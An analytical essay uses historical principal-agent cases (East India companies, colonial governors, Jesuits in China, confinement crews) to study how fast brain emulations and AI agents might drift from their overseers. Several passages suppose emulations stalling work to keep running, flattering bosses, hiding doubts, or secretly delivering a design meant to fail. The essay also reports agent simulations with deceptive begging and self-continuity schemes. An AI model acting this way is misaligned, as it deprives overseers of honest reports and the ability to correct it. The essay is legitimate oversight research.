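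The Dutch company used private profit more deliberately. In Ceylon, it gave senior servants shares in the areca nut trade and could withdraw the shares if anyone infringed its cinnamon monopoly. The governor passed part of his own income down the ranks to keep his subordinates loyal. The company also controlled the transfer of money to Europe, so a servant who had grown rich too quickly would have trouble getting his fortune home.

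That last control broke down. In a 1996 article that Erikson and Bearman summarize, Julia Adams traced the failure of the Dutch company's controls to its English rival, which gave Dutch servants more ways to send money home. A servant who could use English channels had less to fear from his own employer. Erikson and Bearman also draw on Adams to explain why Dutch trade stagnated. The company ran everything through Batavia, where officials lived off existing revenues and neglected new markets such as direct trade with China.

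Erikson and Bearman contrast the Dutch company's strictness with the English company's willingness to appease its servants. The contrast seems overstated, given how much the Dutch allowed in Ceylon, and the companies differed in many other ways. Adams's point about money transfers is more useful. Private profit tied a Dutch servant to his company only while he needed the company in order to enjoy that profit.

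The best quantitative evidence on control concerns lower-ranking men. *Agents with Principles* (Wezel and Ruef 2017) used personnel records of more than half a million seafarers whom the Dutch company employed between 1700 and 1796. When the company treated private trade as subordinate to its chain of command, monitoring reduced desertion. When it put private trade above the chain of command, social bonds among the men were more effective. One plausible reason is that officers with their own cargoes to look after monitored the men poorly. Desertion differs from drift, since a sailor can run away without any change in his aims, but the result still suggests asking what the people who monitor a fast mind stand to gain from its work.

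### Patrons and promotion

Money was only one reason to go east. A company servant who wanted to rise needed friends at home, and they might expect more from him than the company did. In 1733 Lord Egmont called on John Drummond, a director of the English company, to ask him to find a cousin a post in Madras. Drummond promised to do what he could and asked for a note by Wednesday. Thirty years earlier Thomas Pitt, the governor of Madras, had complained that London was sending him three times as many merchants and writers as he needed. He would gladly have sent some back to their friends, who he supposed had been happy to get rid of them.

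Patronage could give a delegate two principals. John Roach, who sat on the governor's council in Madras in the 1720s, was one of Drummond's clients. In a letter that Mentz quotes, Roach asked for Drummond's continued friendship and patronage while he served the company "with honour and fidelity." These aims needn't conflict, but senior men in Madras also did favors for Drummond's other clients, whether or not the company needed them. An emulation could develop a similar loyalty to the one member of the laboratory team who always argued for giving it more time.

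Ambition could also make disobedience attractive. Hill (2010) observes that the British Empire often promoted officials whose insubordination had succeeded. If a governor expects to be promoted for succeeding, and wants the promotion twice as much as he fears the disgrace of failing, he has reason to disobey whenever his chance of success is better than one in three. His government would want far better odds, because it would have to pay for a failed war.

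The government could have tried to deter misconduct by paying governors an efficiency wage, which is more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they had more to lose if dismissed. Hill tested whether the Colonial Office did this, using data on governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911. Once the telegraph reached a colony, London could dismiss a governor sooner after learning of his misconduct. A governor who misbehaved would then collect the extra pay for less time, so a smaller salary should have deterred him equally well. Salaries were about £34 a year lower after a colony joined the telegraph network, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

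Hill took this as evidence against an efficiency wage, but the effect may have been too small to detect. Suppose a governor on £4,000 a year could earn £2,000 elsewhere and expects to serve for twenty years. If the telegraph brings dismissal three months sooner, he loses three more months of the extra £2,000 a year, out of twenty years' worth. The Colonial Office could cut his salary by only about £25 and deter him as well as before, and that cut is smaller than the £30 standard error of Hill's estimate.

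The evidence on disease is stronger. Governors in unhealthy colonies could expect to die sooner, so they had fewer years of extra pay to lose. An employer relying on an efficiency wage should therefore have paid them more, but the Colonial Office paid them less. Healthier colonies may also have attracted more settlers and needed larger governments, which could explain their higher salaries. Hill's dissertation, *The Agency Problem of Empire*, adds that the pattern of pay persisted even when local conditions changed. If salaries hardly responded to anything, the fact that they did not respond to the telegraph is weak evidence about why they were high.

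Hill concludes that the Colonial Office relied mainly on settlers to check its governors. It gave settler assemblies power over domestic policy, starting with Nova Scotia in 1848, because people who lived under a governor could see what he did and had reason to object. A laboratory could copy this arrangement only if somebody with a stake in the work lived alongside the emulation at a similar speed.

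### What an emulation could want instead

An emulated researcher has no use for a merchant's bribe, because no one inside the computer trades in goods such as indigo. But it also has no private trade to lose, so its principals can't threaten it with the loss of a fortune, as the East India Company could threaten its servants.

Money could still tempt an emulation if it helped people the emulation cares about. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, so an early emulation might well leave a family behind. A rival laboratory could offer to pay for a daughter's education. At 1,000 times human speed, the emulation would live through about 19 years in one week of the daughter's life, and nobody knows whether the offer would still tempt it after that long.

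A researcher with nothing to buy can still have ambitions, and overlooking them is the larger mistake. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, apply the same theory to the company's agents and to American university faculty. They argue that where reputation matters, an employer can strengthen incentives and deter less able applicants by giving employees freedom. If the laboratory scanned a professor, the emulation would start with that person's hopes for recognition. But the laboratory would find it hard to reward the emulation with freedom if slow replies already left it on its own for 2.7 years at a time.

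Several other things could take the place of money. Each could distort the work, and each could also give the principals something to offer.

| What the emulation could want | How this could distort its work | How its principals could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | It exaggerates how much work remains | Grant more time for results that others have verified |
| More copies of itself | It recommends projects that suit its own skills | Consider candor as well as results when choosing whom to copy |
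| Continued running | It avoids finishing the job | Promise to keep running it after the job ends |
| Credit for discoveries | It hides doubts about a promising result | Give credit for admitted mistakes and failed approaches |
| Influence over what the laboratory builds | It favors evidence for the design it prefers | Give it a say, and have others check its evidence |

The Dutch company had to judge advice from people who stood to profit from it. Its managers believed that employees had a financial interest in war. When Governor Van Eck of Ceylon wanted to attack the king of Kandy, the government in Batavia agreed only after he promised not to profit personally or prolong the fighting. Nierstrasz reports that Van Eck kept his promise and still got a share of the loot. An emulation that asks for another century of computing time may be right about what the problem requires, but it would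 benefit from the time even if it were wrong. It can't make a promise like Van Eck's, because the computing time it needs to do the work is also its reward.

A wish to keep running could cause more trouble. An emulation that expects its principals to turn it off once the problem is solved has a reason to leave it unsolved, much as a captain had a reason to stay in the East. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He thinks they would see this as choosing not to remember part of their lives rather than as death. But he is describing a highly competitive economy, in which minds that accept such endings would presumably get more work. A laboratory that chose someone for their research skill couldn't be sure that their emulation would accept being turned off.

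### Competition for hardware

Hanson also explains why emulations might compete for the computers they run on. Once an emulation exists, making another worker requires only more hardware. Employers would keep adding copies as long as each one earned more than its hardware cost, and the extra workers would push wages down. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs. An emulation would then have to spend much of its income on staying active. Running faster would cost more, roughly in proportion to the speed, and mark higher status.

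Hanson assumed that other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived. AI's progress since then makes that very unlikely. In any case, a laboratory with a handful of emulations would allocate its chips by decision rather than through a labor market, and whoever made those decisions would have something like Drummond's power over careers in Madras. Hanson expects emulations to flatter their bosses more than people do now and to criticize them less. That would be a serious fault in a researcher whose principals depend on its reports.

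Competition to be copied could also encourage risk-taking. Hanson thinks employers would want steady workers but would prefer trainees whose results vary widely, since they could copy the best one many times. A trainee who knew this would have reason to take risks, just as a governor had reason to disobey orders if he expected to be promoted when disobedience succeeded. The laboratory might then copy a trainee who had succeeded by luck.

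The wish to retire rich has an equivalent too. If cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, running an emulation at 1,000 times human speed for fifteen days would cost as much as running it at human speed for 41 years, so a comfortable retirement would be a cheap reward for the laboratory to promise. Hanson points out that running a retiree very slowly would be cheaper still, but this saves money only by giving the retiree less life. At a thousandth of human speed, an emulation would experience less than nine hours a year, at the same cost per hour experienced.

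The same promise would be far more expensive on the hardware djbinder describes, which costs $40,000 an hour to run an emulation at five times human speed. Retirement at human speed would cost about $8,000 an hour, or $70 million a year. An emulation that knew this might doubt that its principals would keep paying once they no longer needed it. It would then have more reason to draw out the work, or to listen to anyone else who offered to run it. A rival laboratory with spare chips could weaken the principals' control over the emulation, as the English company weakened the Dutch company's control over its servants.

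Rewards and penalties would also be hard to time. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through Yale's thirty years of patience in eleven days. If its principal reviewed results every two weeks, it would wait longer for each reward or penalty than Yale's whole career in trade lasted. Faster checks could allow quicker rewards, but only for work that a person or machine could judge quickly. The emulation would then have reason to choose work that was easy to score.

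None of this transfers directly to AI agents. They begin without a family, a salary or memories of an earlier career, and they may not value credit or status. An agent might still seek computing time and continued operation, because both are useful for almost any task. But its principals couldn't rely on either as a reward. If the agent wanted computing time only to finish its task, promising it more time afterward would give it no reason to behave well.

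## Capture by local people, and what isolation changes

Local capture is drift that comes from a delegate's dependence on, or attachment to, the people they work among. Some delegates came to want things they had not wanted before because of these ties, but a merchant could also make his fortune in Surat and come home with the same aims.

Bribery differs from capture because it can change what an official does without changing his aims. An official who takes a ruler's money to sign one treaty may serve his employer faithfully the next morning, while a captured official would favor the ruler without being paid. Capture is harder to distinguish from honest learning about a place. An official at an Indian court usually knew more about it than the government that had sent him, so some of his objections to his orders were right. If his principals would agree with him once they knew everything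 he knew, he has learned something. Otherwise, he has probably drifted. This test was hard for the principals to apply because they depended on the same official for most of the facts.

### Dependence, attachment and adopted standards

Many of the East India Company's new servants reached Calcutta with little money and borrowed from a banian, a Bengali broker who also found them goods and buyers. Lending could make a company servant just as dependent on local people. In Madras, Paul Benfield and other company servants lent large sums to the nawab of Arcot, a neighboring ruler, who could repay them only if he had land to tax. Whether or not they liked the nawab, they needed him to stay solvent. In 1773 the company's troops helped him seize the small, rich kingdom of Tanjore. The directors in London ordered Madras to return it to its raja and sent Lord Pigot as governor to carry out the order.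 Benfield protested that the nawab had already promised him part of Tanjore's revenue. In August 1776 the majority of Pigot's council, several of whom also had money at stake, had the governor arrested, and he died in confinement the next year.

An agent can grow attached to local people through affection and daily life. James Achilles Kirkpatrick, who represented the company at the court of Hyderabad from the late 1790s, spoke the court's languages, wore its dress, and around 1800 married Khair un-Nissa, a young noblewoman of the city. The governor-general, Lord Wellesley, ordered an inquiry but left him in his post. Kirkpatrick had served the company well in 1798, when he helped disarm a force at Hyderabad led by French officers. He later objected to Wellesley's harsh treatment of Indian rulers. His marriage may have changed his loyalties, or he may have learned enough to see that the policy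 was bad.

A delegate can also start to judge his own conduct by local standards. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, pressed the raja of Benares for extra money in wartime. He later defended this to Parliament partly by citing the powers that Indian sovereigns customarily held over men in the raja's position. Edmund Burke, who led the impeachment of Hastings, called this kind of argument "geographical morality." The House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Hastings may have believed the argument when he demanded the money, or he may have adopted it later for his defense.

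### Who the locals would be

A team of emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed in a closed virtual office would have no lenders or debtors, no foreign court to please, and no one outside the team to marry. People in the laboratory would be too slow to befriend, since a ten-second greeting would last almost three hours for the team. What happened to Benfield and Kirkpatrick required other parties with interests of their own, and the office has none. By Bartha's test for analogies, the comparison fails here because the office lacks the feature on which this cause of drift depends. In this respect the office is much safer than Surat, and stories about officials who went over to an Indian court give no reason to expect the same of the team.

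This holds only if nobody in or near the office can take the place of the locals. The researchers' own colleagues might. Hanson expects teams of emulations to start work together, end together and mostly socialize among themselves. He also expects copies of one person to trust each other more than family members or identical twins do now. Such colleagues would begin with the laboratory's aims, so they could not draw anyone toward a rival's. But they could come to share an interest in keeping the team together, and a researcher who wanted to report a problem would risk losing the only friends available. If the team were all copies of one person, they might also drift the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that all was well.

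An AI system that the team was studying would be more like a foreign court. Researchers trying to make the system safe might question it for subjective years and come to rely on its help, enjoy its company, and accept its arguments about what counts as safe behavior. Unlike a colleague, it might have had aims from the start that the laboratory would reject. It could also run as fast as the researchers do, which would make it far better company than their slower principals.

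The team would get no companionship from whoever runs the hardware, but would depend on them to keep it running. If an outside firm owns the machines, the team has a reason to please that firm as well as the laboratory.

### What a sealed group loses

In Surat, letters from home, the yearly fleet and the hope of returning helped to correct bad habits. A newcomer could notice that the house kept its accounts strangely, and a man who expected to go home had to consider how he would explain himself there. A sealed team of emulations loses these corrections, and may have no home to return to. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the laboratory would have to send in someone new every 8.8 hours to match the fleet's yearly arrival.

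Sealing the office therefore keeps out both people who might capture the team and people who might notice it going wrong. How much this matters depends on how much a group changes in isolation, which researchers have studied by confining people together.

### Crews who stop calling

In June 2010, three Russian men, two European men and one Chinese man entered sealed chambers in Moscow and stayed for 520 days on a simulated flight to Mars called Mars-500. They could reach mission control only by e-mail or video message, according to *Progressive Adaptation in Physical Activity and Neuromuscular Performance during 520d Confinement*, and delays grew to as much as 20 minutes as the simulated ship moved away.

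Every week the men filled in a questionnaire about conflicts. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement*, counted 41 reports of conflict with mission control and only eight of conflict within the crew. The details suggest something milder than a crew turning against its principals. The men completed 444 questionnaires, so fewer than one in ten mentioned a conflict with mission control, and two men made 85 percent of all the conflict reports. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing and were less frequent after it (12 reports) than before it (23). One reason to suspect that some men kept quiet about conflicts is that one of the two who reported the most had scored lowest of the six on a test of how much people try to make a good impression.

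Silence from a crew may be the more worrying sign. Space psychologists call a crew's gradual withdrawal from mission control "detachment". *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Mars-500 crew told mission control less and less about its problems and made more decisions based on its own knowledge and values. At times mission control no longer understood the situation on board well enough to give practical advice. Because neither side could quickly check what the other thought, both acted on assumptions and grew more dissatisfied.

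The same researchers looked for detachment again in SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated moon mission in the same chambers. The crew was three women and three men, four of them Russian and two American. For about the first ten days and the last ten, they could telephone mission control without delay. In between, every message took five minutes each way. They made 320 calls in the first ten days, lasting 11 hours in all, and 34 calls in the last ten, lasting 77 minutes.

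The telephone worked without delay in both periods, so the delay can't have directly caused the difference, although three months of it may have broken the crew's habit of calling. The crew also had much more to ask at the start, when everything was new. Other measures fell less sharply. The crew sent 200 video messages in the first week and 115 to 120 a week near the end, and mentioned problems and requests less often. Supolkina and colleagues interpret part of the decline as healthy adaptation by people who had learned their jobs. If a laboratory's emulations stopped asking questions, it would also be unsure whether this was healthy adaptation, and could find out only by checking their work.

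These studies provide little evidence about the effect of delay by itself. The crew's voices rose in pitch around the time the delay began, which suggests strain, but no matching crew lived in the chambers without a delay. The waits were also very short compared with those a fast mind would face. A laboratory running an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would have to answer within 1.2 seconds to keep the emulation's wait to Mars-500's 20 minutes.

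A crew may resent its principals even when there is no delay. *Living on the edge*, a study based on interviews with people who had lived in isolation, describes detachment as partly displacement, in which crew members build up negative emotions and direct them at mission control. This can grow into shared resistance to mission control's advice. A team of emulations that had to get along for subjective decades would have a strong motive to direct its bad feelings at the laboratory, however considerate the laboratory was.

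### Groups that split, and groups that grow alike

Isolation doesn't always unite a group. Members of the SIRIUS-19 crew began to communicate more similarly and to describe one another as more like themselves. A measure of cohesion based on which crewmates they would choose to work with rose from 0.56 to 0.67, but the same measure for leisure fell from 0.78 to 0.56. Another confinement study, *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior*, found that five members of a crew grew closer in their goals while the sixth moved away from them.

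Antarctic crews have fared worse. Concordia is a French and Italian station that is hard to reach or leave in winter. Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, followed a crew of about a dozen there for ten months, using questionnaires and wearable sensors that recorded who was near whom. Loneliness and conflict increased, cohesion fell, and people became more suspicious of each other. By the ninth month they kept mainly to others of their own nationality. Crew members also reported more suspicion when they had more contact with others, so it isn't clear that more contact would have helped. Basner, Rennie and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, analyzed sensor data from 21 people over two earlier winters at Concordia and also found lower cohesion in the second half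 of each winter.

For a laboratory, a divided team might be less dangerous than a united one. London learned about William Lesk's conduct because he and the merchants in Surat had fallen out, and each side wrote home about the other. A united team might send no such warning.

People can also grow alike without intending to. In *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter*, Harrington, Gubian and colleagues (2019) recorded 11 people from a British station reading a list of words before they left for Antarctica, and four more times while they were there. After several months the group showed the first stages of a common accent. Their pronunciation of some vowels had moved closer together. They had also begun, as a group, to pronounce the vowel in "flow" farther forward in the mouth, a change that moving toward their average would not explain.

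The researchers had also built a computer model in which 11 simulated speakers, each starting from one person's recordings, talked in random pairs. Each time a listener heard a word, it stored the new sound and discarded an old one. After 5,000 such exchanges, the model predicted the direction of the real changes better than chance, though it exaggerated their size. Remembering what others said was enough to change how each simulated speaker talked, without any desire to fit in or anything to gain.

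Picking up an accent is harmless, but members of a research team also pick up habits from each other, such as how much evidence they expect before they call a result established. If each researcher accepts slightly weaker evidence after seeing colleagues do so, the team's standard could fall without anyone deciding to lower it. The study doesn't show that this happens to standards of evidence, which differ from accents because people can argue about them and rarely argue about pronunciation.

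### From months to subjective decades

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the full length of Mars-500 in twelve and a half hours. A subjective century is about 70 times as long as that mission. None of these studies can show whether the changes they found would continue, level off or reverse over a century. *When people start getting real* includes a later SIRIUS mission, but covers only 240 days of confinement in it.

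The crews also differed from a team of emulations in ways that make it hard to know which group would change more. They had volunteered, knew roughly when they would get out, and expected to see their families again. This probably kept them closer to mission control than a team with no return date would be. But they also lived with physical discomforts that a virtual office could avoid, and a more comfortable team might quarrel less. The Concordia winterers had months of darkness and an average temperature of −60 °C outside, and one of the Mars-500 men slept badly for much of the mission.

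Telling mission control less is also very different from rejecting its aims. All six Mars-500 men finished the mission, and the researchers found no serious unresolved conflicts. These studies are good evidence that a few months of isolation can change how a group deals with its principals, but much weaker evidence that isolation changes what its members want.

In Mars-500, stable differences between the men accounted for an average of 55 percent of the variation in how they reported feeling, and most of these differences showed up early. A short trial could therefore help a laboratory choose whom to emulate by revealing a good deal about how each candidate copes. A team running at 1,000 times human speed would finish a trial as long as Mars-500 in one night. The laboratory could run a subjective decade in under four days, which no space agency can do with a human crew.

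### AI agents left to themselves

AI agents can influence each other without feeling lonely. They read what other agents write and adjust what they do next, much like the simulated speakers in the accent study. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of agents played a naming game and settled on shared names without central direction. The groups also developed biases that single agents did not have, so a laboratory that tested each agent alone would have missed them. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) reports that a large enough committed minority could also overturn an established convention.

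*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that agents may act alike because they had the same training rather than because they share a norm. To tell which, the researchers privately asked each agent what it expected the others to do and what it thought they ought to do.

*Emergence World* (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. They could talk, trade, propose laws and vote on them. They could also steal, hit each other and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade these acts. An agent that ran out of energy died. Four of the towns each used a different AI model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed all four models.

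| Model | Survivors in its own town | Articles added to the town's constitution | Violent or criminal acts as a share of all actions, own town | The same share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 32 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 12 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The model mattered more than anything else, but the other agents in the town seem to have mattered too. The Grok agents committed about a tenth as many offenses per action in the mixed town as they did among themselves. Part of this difference could be due to timing, because the Grok town died out within four days and the mixed town lasted longer. The increase for Claude rests on three acts out of 8,168, too few to conclude that living with other models made it behave worse.

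Some of the towns developed odd habits. The Claude agents cast 98 percent of their votes on 58 proposals in favor, and passed laws on matters such as a tax on inaction. Ten agents running on one model might well agree that often without any pressure to conform. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but in 18 confirmed cases an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none when the town's ledger showed that it had some. The Gemini agents kept up elaborate shared stories that didn't match the records.

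In the mixed town, the agents voted to create a new member called Lux. The town's system marked the proposal as carried out, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux. They adopted a welcome protocol and published a letter telling the newcomer that its arrival would change everything. Anyone outside the town could have checked the list of residents and told them that Lux did not exist.

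*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest run with detailed results, in which six agents ran for about twelve weeks on four different models. The agents came to sound alike in group conversations, while the work they did on their own became easier to tell apart. They also invented institutions, including a system in which agents signed records of each other's memories to vouch that each was still the same continuing agent. But people repaired the agents' failures and built things the agents asked for. A few weeks into the run, the researchers also removed a standing instruction against self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life," which makes the agents' interest in proving their continued existence less surprising.

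Both experiments gave their agents access to the internet, so nobody can attribute the agents' habits to isolation alone. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) comes closer to isolating its agents. It used groups of three that remembered nothing between turns and shared a store of text that steadily decayed. Their themes lasted longer than the text because the agents kept rewriting what they read. OpenLife also stored what its agents learned as text, while their underlying models stayed the same. Principals could read or delete such text, which they can't do with the habits of a crew in a sealed chamber.

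### The price of a sealed room

The East India Company could have protected its servants from local capture by keeping them aboard ship, but they would then have bought very little cotton, because the brokers who might mislead them were also the people who knew the prices. Isolating a team of fast researchers would likewise cut it off from information it needs whenever its problem concerns the outside world.

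How much the team loses depends on the problem. Mathematicians could work in a sealed room for a long time, because a computer in the room could check their proofs. Researchers who wanted to know how a new AI system behaves after training would need someone outside to train it. If that took a month, a team running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the wait as 82 years. Pausing the team would spare it years of theorizing without evidence, but would give up most of the advantage of speed. A team that never received the result might produce the plausible-sounding non-solution that one reader of davidad's plan feared.

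Contact with outsiders exposes an isolated mind to influence again, and the influence need not be subtle. One OpenLife agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited e-mail and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. Another built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. An emulated researcher would probably be warier of strangers, but could still be misled by someone who chose which experimental results to send in.

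A laboratory could reduce the risk by letting in measurements but not conversation, and by recording who sent each item. This would work well for an experiment on cells, but less well for one on an AI system that might be trying to influence the people studying it, because the measurements would consist of things the system had written or done. The laboratory could have two researchers question the system while the others worked only from summaries of its behavior. Those two would be the most likely to drift, and the rest of the team would depend on them much as London depended on its representative in Hyderabad.

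## Drift through conviction, interpretation and faulty learning

A laboratory could pay its emulations nothing and isolate them in a virtual office. That would rule out private trade, which was the most common complaint in the East India Company's Black Book, as well as most of the influences that won over the Company's officials at Indian courts. The principals' safety would then depend on how much drift remained. A delegate with nothing to gain can still become convinced that its principals are wrong, as some officers of the Kwantung Army may have done, or interpret its instructions in a way the principals never intended. An emulation could also change because the program imitates human learning badly.

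### The Jesuits and the Chinese rites

The Jesuits, members of a Catholic religious order, took vows of poverty and obedience, so those who went to China from the 1580s could not keep any fortune they made. Their primary goal was to spread Catholicism, according to Modern History Sourcebook's *The Chinese Rites Controversy, 1715*. The educated Chinese they hoped to convert were attached to Confucianism and honored their ancestors with prostrations, incense and offerings of food and drink. Matteo Ricci, one of the mission's founders, let converts continue these ceremonies. Most later Jesuits in China agreed with him that the ceremonies were civil expressions of respect. Dominican and Franciscan missionaries generally thought that they were superstitious worship and that no Christian could take part.

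The encyclopedia entry *Chinese Rites Controversy* dates the dispute from the 1630s to 1939. Rome banned the rites in 1645 after a Dominican described them, then permitted them in 1656 after a Jesuit described them differently. Clement XI banned them in 1704 and again in 1715, and in 1742 Benedict XIV made missionaries swear not to reopen the question. Pius XII's 1939 decree allowed most of the ceremonies on the grounds that customs had changed over the centuries, without conceding that Ricci had been right.

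Each side believed it was the faithful one. A Jesuit who allowed the rites in the 1660s was following the latest papal ruling. In 1659 Rome had also told new missionaries to leave local customs alone unless they were plainly contrary to religion and morals, and both sides could claim to be following that instruction. In 1668 Domingo Navarrete, a Dominican, signed an agreement that allowed the rites, and six weeks later he finished a long attack on them. He thought God was letting the Chinese authorities persecute the mission because missionaries had tolerated superstition. His Jesuit opponents answered that forbidding the rites would put the salvation of the Chinese at risk.

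One could object that this was local capture. Jesuits ran the emperor's observatory, mixed with scholars at court and needed permission to stay in the country. In 1706 the Kangxi emperor ordered missionaries who wanted a permit to promise to follow Ricci's rules. From then on, a Jesuit who condemned the rites would have risked his place in China.

But Ricci had formed his view roughly a century before that order, and living in China didn't lead every missionary to the same view. The Franciscan Antonio Caballero arrived in 1633 and still opposed the rites 35 years later. Domenico Sarpetri, a Dominican who had studied the rites for eight years, sided with the Jesuits against his own superior. The Jesuits' dependence on the court probably made their opinion more comfortable to hold, but it can't fully explain it.

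A missionary's religious order seems to have predicted his opinion better than his years in China did, so the missionaries must have brought some of their disagreement with them from Europe. To that extent, the Jesuits had not drifted. Rome had sent men whose way of reasoning led them to conclusions it later rejected. A laboratory could make the same mistake when choosing whom to scan.

An emulation would not have to please an emperor, as the Jesuits in China did, but it could become just as sure that its mission required something its principals had forbidden. At 1,000 times human speed, a team of emulations could experience 97 years, the time between the bans of 1645 and 1742, in five weeks. Offering or withholding computing time would have little effect on a delegate that thought obedience would ruin the work. Benedict XIV could try to end the argument by forbidding people to discuss it,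 but a laboratory that did the same would lose the research it had built the emulation to do.

### What an order means

The missionaries knew that Rome wanted converts who had given up superstition, but they disagreed about what counted as superstition. Norton (2015), in *Principal Agent Relations and the Decline of the Royal African Company*, argues that scholars of principals and agents should pay more attention to such disputes. Most theories focus on information, especially what the agent knows and the principal doesn't. Norton wants them to also cover how each side interprets what both know, and calls the resulting struggles "meaning games."

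The Royal African Company received the English monopoly on trade with West Africa in 1672 and shipped enslaved people to the West Indies. Its men along the coast reported to Cape Coast Castle, in what is now Ghana. One of them, Richard Thelwall, heard that his superiors at the castle wondered why a trading post was still in disrepair. He replied that his workers had mended the dwelling house, but that the corn room had to wait until new thatch was ready, because rain would wash away the walls if they removed the old thatch first. His superiors already knew that the roof was unfinished, and Thelwall was arguing that the delay showed care rather than idleness.

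Some of these men seem to have been more confused than dishonest. In 1683 the company expected Mark Bedford Whiting to sell goods at the castle's prices, but he couldn't do so because an unlicensed English trader nearby was underselling him. In January 1696 Thomas Willson, who feared an attack on his fort, wrote that he had "no orders what we must do in any case whatsoever." He begged for men and gunpowder for weeks, and in February the castle sent him a cheese, a piece of beef and some bread.

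Much of Norton's evidence comes from letters in which men defended themselves to their superiors, and a dishonest man could have claimed to be confused. Norton accepts that dishonesty may also have been a serious problem. But neither higher pay nor a threat of dismissal would have helped Whiting work out which of two incompatible demands to meet.

Norton traces the unworkable orders to the company's own position as an agent of the crown, to which it had to keep showing that it deserved its monopoly. It maintained expensive forts, supplied enslaved people to every colony whatever the price there, and let planters pay late, often in sugar that it resold at a loss. Its unlicensed competitors did well trading only from ships, but the forts were visible proof that the company was building something lasting for England. A man on the coast who decided that his fort was a waste of money might have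 been right about the trade but missed that the company needed the fort to justify its monopoly.

A laboratory also answers to others, such as investors, a board and a government. Suppose it tells an emulation to spend half its time on a test that the emulation considers useless. The government may require the test, or the team may have made a mistake. An emulation that must wait 2.7 years for an explanation will probably guess the reason. It could also decide that its real principal is the public, which the laboratory says it serves, and that loyalty to the public allows it to ignore the team.

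John Carter's letters suggest that a delegate might welcome more supervision partly because it strengthens his standing with outsiders. Carter ran the company's post at Whydah in the 1680s and wanted his own boat to carry letters to and from the castle. In Norton's reading, his authority among the ship captains, local traders and kings he dealt with depended on his visible connection with the company. An emulation that works alone has no outsiders to impress, so it would have one less reason to keep asking for orders.

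### Fifty years with one phrase

Suppose the laboratory tells an emulation to "make AI safe" and runs it at 1,000 times human speed. After eighteen days, it will have spent fifty years thinking about the phrase.

At first the agent takes "safe" to mean that an AI system does not deceive the people who run it. After a few years it notices that a perfectly honest system could do great harm for a bad owner, so it starts working out who should be allowed to own one. By the twentieth year it doubts that any company should, including the laboratory. By the fiftieth it has concluded that the safest thing it can do is hand over a design that will quietly fail.

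The team would probably accept the early steps, argue about the middle ones and reject the last. Nobody has bribed or flattered the emulation, and it can still sincerely describe its aim in the same three words.

Small disagreements are enough to produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the emulation revises its interpretation ten times, and that the team has an independent 90 percent chance of accepting each revision. The chance that the team would accept all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. After thirty revisions, the chance is about 4 percent. A careful thinker would catch some of its earlier mistakes, which would improve these odds. But an emulation with only its own judgment to go by could mistake a sound step for an error and undo it.

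### Telling insight from drift

The laboratory may have wanted some of those revisions. If a researcher understood a problem no better after fifty years of work, the computing time would have been wasted.

One could judge an official at an Indian court by asking whether his principals would have agreed with him if they had known everything he knew. This test is harder to apply to the emulation, because the team could learn everything the emulation knows only by living through the same fifty years of thought. The team members might drift in the same way during those years, and they would then approve of the emulation's conclusions because they shared its errors.

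It is better to judge a changed view by the aims the team had when it gave the order. The change is insight if the team, with those aims, would accept the reasons for it once it understood them, and drift if the team would need different aims to find them convincing. An emulation that discovers a flaw in the laboratory's favorite design can point to the flaw. But if it has come to care more about the AI system it studies than about the people that system might harm, it cannot justify that change by what the team asked for.

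Sometimes the question has no answer yet. The laboratory may never have considered who should own a safe AI, in which case its aims don't settle whether the emulation's view is right. Rome was in a similar position over the rites, since the Church worked out the line between superstition and civil custom partly by arguing about cases like that one. If principals haven't decided what they want, a delegate can't discover it or depart from it, but can ask them to decide or decide for them.

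The team's agreement is also weaker evidence for the new view than it looks, because an emulation that had rehearsed an argument for twenty years might persuade a tired team of something false in one afternoon. The team would have more reason to trust the view if it led to a result that others could check without the emulation's help.

The laboratory could tell the emulation to report any change of view and follow the old interpretation until somebody replied. That would prevent the worst surprises, and nobody would first have to decide what kind of change it was. But at 1,000 times human speed, the emulation might spend years of its own time waiting for a reply while doing work it believed to be pointless, and few people do such work well.

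### A brain that learns slightly wrongly

Everything so far assumes that the emulation thinks as its original would have after the same experiences. djbinder, who estimated an emulation's speed and cost, doubts this would be easy to achieve.

An emulation needs a map of one person's neurons and their connections, and rules for how those connections change with experience. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal within a few milliseconds, but they know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours to weeks. The methods that show single connections across a whole brain destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch a brain learn over time.

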